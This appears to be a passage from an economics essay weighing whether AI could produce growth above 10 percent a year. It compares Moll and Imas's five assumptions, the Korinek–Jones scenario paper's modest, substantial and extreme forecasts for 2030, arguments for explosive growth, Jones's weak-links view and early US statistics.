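Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows double-digit growth, because automation removes the shortage of workers that normally makes each extra machine less useful. If automation raised the weight of machines in production from the usual 0.3 to 0.9, doubling the number of machines would raise output by 87 percent instead of 23, and much of the extra output could pay for more machines. But they object that this could happen soon only if five assumptions all hold.

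1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy. Adoption is already wide but still shallow. In a survey of 6,000 executives by Bloom and co-authors, which Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance summarises, about 70 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. They might instead spend their money on messy jobs that AI can't do, on goods that need scarce physical inputs, or on "relational" services, where the customer wants to deal with a person.
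3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value. The more an economy depends on weak links, the more damage an attack on one of them can do. In Jones's example, a criminal uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.
5. AI automates research, and technology grows explosively as a result.

The assumption about spending is less obvious than the others. Real GDP growth is an average of how fast the output of each good grows, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose AI doubles the output of some goods every year, the output of everything else grows 2 percent a year, and people at first spend a tenth of their money on the automated goods. GDP grows about 12 percent in the first year. But the automated goods become cheaper, and with a σ of 0.5 their share of spending roughly halves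 each year. GDP growth drops to about 7 percent in the second year, 5 percent in the third and 3 percent in the fourth, even though AI keeps doubling the output of the same goods.

New goods can have a similar effect by drawing spending away from the goods whose output grows fastest. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Philip Trammell writes that GDP has "no necessary connection to any intuitive notion of technological capacity". But he doesn't consider this a very strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation.

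Machines also don't always replace people in jobs that machines can do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) observes that machines can already pour coffee, yet a Starbucks barista in Washington earned more than $17 an hour plus tips. Customers with higher incomes were willing to pay for a person. Such preferences would keep some spending on human work even if AI could do everything.

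An older worry is that automation will leave too few buyers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that mass production must decline once automation takes away the wages that pay for the products. But the money from sales still goes to somebody. If it goes to the owners of machines, they can spend it on luxuries or on more machines. Demand falls short only if they try to save more than firms want to invest, and governments can respond to that with tax cuts or public spending. So a lack of buyers seems more likely to interrupt growth than to prevent it permanently.

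Double-digit growth requires all five assumptions to hold at once. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were unrelated, the chance of all five holding would be 17 percent. The combined probability should be higher than that because the assumptions are related. AI good enough to automate most of the economy quickly would probably also automate much of research and leave fewer messy jobs for people.

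Moll has also bet on his view against the philosopher William MacAskill. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If MacAskill wins, Moll gives $40,000 to charity; otherwise MacAskill pays Moll $10,000. At these odds, the bet makes sense for Moll if he thinks the chance of such growth is below 20 percent. Three other people staked another $250,000 in total on the same terms.

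The bet only partly tests the essay's argument, because Moll would win even if the economy grew 12 percent in each of the six years from 2028 to 2033.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to produce growth rates on both sides of this dispute. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper projects. Korinek and Jones both work for Anthropic, and the paper uses data on the use of Claude to estimate how much work AI already affects. Anthropic says on the page for an interactive version, *What will our economic future look like?*, that it wants the transition to AI to benefit society. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, and readers can change the assumptions themselves, so Anthropic's interest is most likely to affect the choice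 of scenarios and how seriously readers take the extreme one.

The main calculation is a product of four numbers:

gain in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × how often people use it for them × gain per use

In the "substantial" scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by 2030. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which represents a 57 percent rise in productivity. GDP rises by more than 8 percent because firms also add machines to do the automated work.

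| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Technology compared with no AI, from new ideas only | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |
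| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow 2 percent a year. AI adds less than half a percentage point to that in the modest scenario and more than 13 points in the extreme one.

The second-to-last rows show who would gain. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Workers in construction, care and other jobs that AI doesn't affect earn a third more than they would have without AI, but office and professional workers earn 11.5 percent less.

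New ideas contribute very little in any scenario. The model uses the standard idea production function with λ at 1 and r at about 0.35. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI raises research effort only as much as it raises GDP. In the extreme scenario, research effort is about 32 percent higher by 2030. If it stayed that much higher, technology would eventually be about 10 percent more advanced, but most of this gain would take decades.

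The model also has no feedback from research to AI. Any improvement AI makes to itself is already included in the assumed gain per use. Korinek and colleagues therefore say that AI's effect on innovation is probably larger than their model shows, and that the model cannot produce the explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues derive.

The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth without explosive technology, so a year or two of double-digit growth doesn't require all five of Moll and Imas's assumptions. AI only has to take over existing office work fast enough. The paper measures growth in logarithms, so its 15.4 percent is nearly 17 percent in ordinary terms. In this scenario, MacAskill would win the bet around the start of 2030.

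The extreme scenario does depend on several of the other assumptions. The model leaves out shortages of demand and catastrophic risks, so it cannot show what would happen if buyers disappeared or an attack shut down the banks. The scenario also needs 56 percent more capital than an economy without AI would have. Korinek and colleagues allow capital to grow faster than past saving rates would imply, arguing that investors around the world can finance computing power and that companies can build it in a year or two. The limits on chips, electricity and finance make this assumption optimistic.

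Growth of 15 percent would also be temporary unless firms automated physical work or found new ideas much faster once AI had taken over most cognitive work. The model covers only cognitive work, which employs about 62 percent of American workers, and leaves out rapid progress in robots.

### The case for growth above 10 percent

Erdil and Besiroglu make the strongest published case that growth could stay above 10 percent. They argue that companies can double their AI workforce along with their machines, and that automating many jobs within a short period would raise output dramatically, as in the extreme scenario. The full argument applies only if physical work is automated too.

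Epoch AI's GATE model gives even faster growth. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI also does about 30 percent of the work, but growth is 15 percent. Investment in AI is much larger in GATE, which probably explains part of the difference.

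Economies have grown this fast before. In a debate published as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. These countries could buy machines and copy methods that already existed, which a country at the frontier of technology cannot do. But their experience shows that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations fast enough for double-digit growth.

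Erdil and Besiroglu also consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This does not show that explosive growth is likely. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the same criticism of Damon Binder's argument that advanced AI would set off an "industrial explosion". In Grilo's view, Binder shows that such an explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

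The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Erdil and Besiroglu write mainly about what happens once AI can replace people broadly, whereas Moll and Imas write about the next 10 to 15 years and decline to discuss 2080 or 2100. Someone could expect 4 percent growth in 2035 and 30 percent growth later without contradicting either essay's main argument.

### Jones's middle position

In his 2026 essay, Jones takes a position between these two. He thinks growth could accelerate, but only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains would come late.

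One of his arguments, quoted by Conversable Economist, is that many earlier inventions, such as better scientific instruments, also automated parts of research without raising the long-run growth rate. This challenges anyone who expects automated research to change the trend quickly. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. These comparisons are a good reason to expect bottlenecks, but they are less informative about an AI that could do nearly all research, since no scientific instrument has come close to that.

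In his example, AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP rises 19 percent. If the change took 20 years, it would add only about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth. That is more than Jones and Tonetti project from past automation but far less than 10 percent growth would require.

The same example also seems to conflict with the extreme scenario in Jones's paper with Korinek, where AI does only about half of cognitive work but GDP rises 32 percent. The 19 percent figure matches the earlier formula for weak links with σ at 0.2 and all other work held fixed. The extreme scenario has a σ of 0.5, much more capital, and displaced workers who can move to other jobs. Choosing between the results therefore means choosing between these assumptions, and no one has measured any of them for an economy with AI this capable.

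GDP could also leave out some of the most valuable results. Conversable Economist suggests that longer, healthier lives might matter more to people than any extra growth. A treatment that gave everyone ten more healthy years might add little to GDP if it were cheap, and could even reduce hospital spending.

### What the US figures can show so early

In May 2026, official statistics showed little sign of AI beyond investment in data centres. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) describes US growth as moderate and says that productivity statistics "have barely ticked up". Even a burst of faster growth would at first be weak evidence of a new trend. Statisticians quote quarterly growth as a yearly rate, so a quarter at 4 percent means that output rose about 1 percent in three months. Growth can also be fast for a whole year without starting a new trend. Korinek and colleagues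 note that US GDP grew 4.7 percent in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom.

Productivity is a better guide than output, which can rise simply because people work more hours. The small change in productivity makes it unlikely that AI had a large effect on the whole economy by then, but it doesn't show which of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios the economy is in. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it for those tasks about a tenth of the time, so it was involved in only 1.4 percent of all work. Putting those numbers into their formula gives a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024, which an ordinary revision to the statistics could hide. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

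Some of the recent growth comes from building AI rather than using it. If spending on data centres rises by 0.7 percent of GDP in a year, it directly adds 0.7 percentage points to growth, minus the share spent on imported chips. This happens even if the data centres later stand idle. IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP figures can therefore overstate AI's immediate contribution while understating its wider effect on productivity. Output per hour can mislead in a similar way, because output includes the equipment that American firms make for data centres.

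The statistics also don't show most of what AI produces. When a law firm pays an AI company $100,000 and charges its clients the same as before, GDP doesn't change, because statisticians subtract the $100,000 from the law firm's output as a cost. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing power reached $219 billion in 2025, up 142 percent in a year. After adjusting for the falling price of a given level of AI performance, they find that AI output grew more than 2,000 percent.

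That number can't simply be added to GDP growth. Korinek and McKelvey assume that the value of AI's output rises in proportion to its benchmark scores, and acknowledge that this is uncertain. If an AI writes 20 times as much text and nobody finds it more useful, the economy has gained nothing. Progress on benchmarks can therefore be very fast while the gains in paid work remain small, as expected from the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities.

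Executives surveyed by Bloom and co-authors said AI had done little for productivity in the past three years but would double productivity growth over the next three. If output per hour grew 4 percent a year for several years, that growth would be hard to explain as a temporary boom.

Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI improves and spreads, though Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) adds that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. The share of work that people do with AI should give an earlier signal than GDP. That share was 1.4 percent in mid-2026. To reach the levels in the scenarios by the start of 2030, it would have to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, 14 months in the substantial one and nine or ten months in the extreme one.
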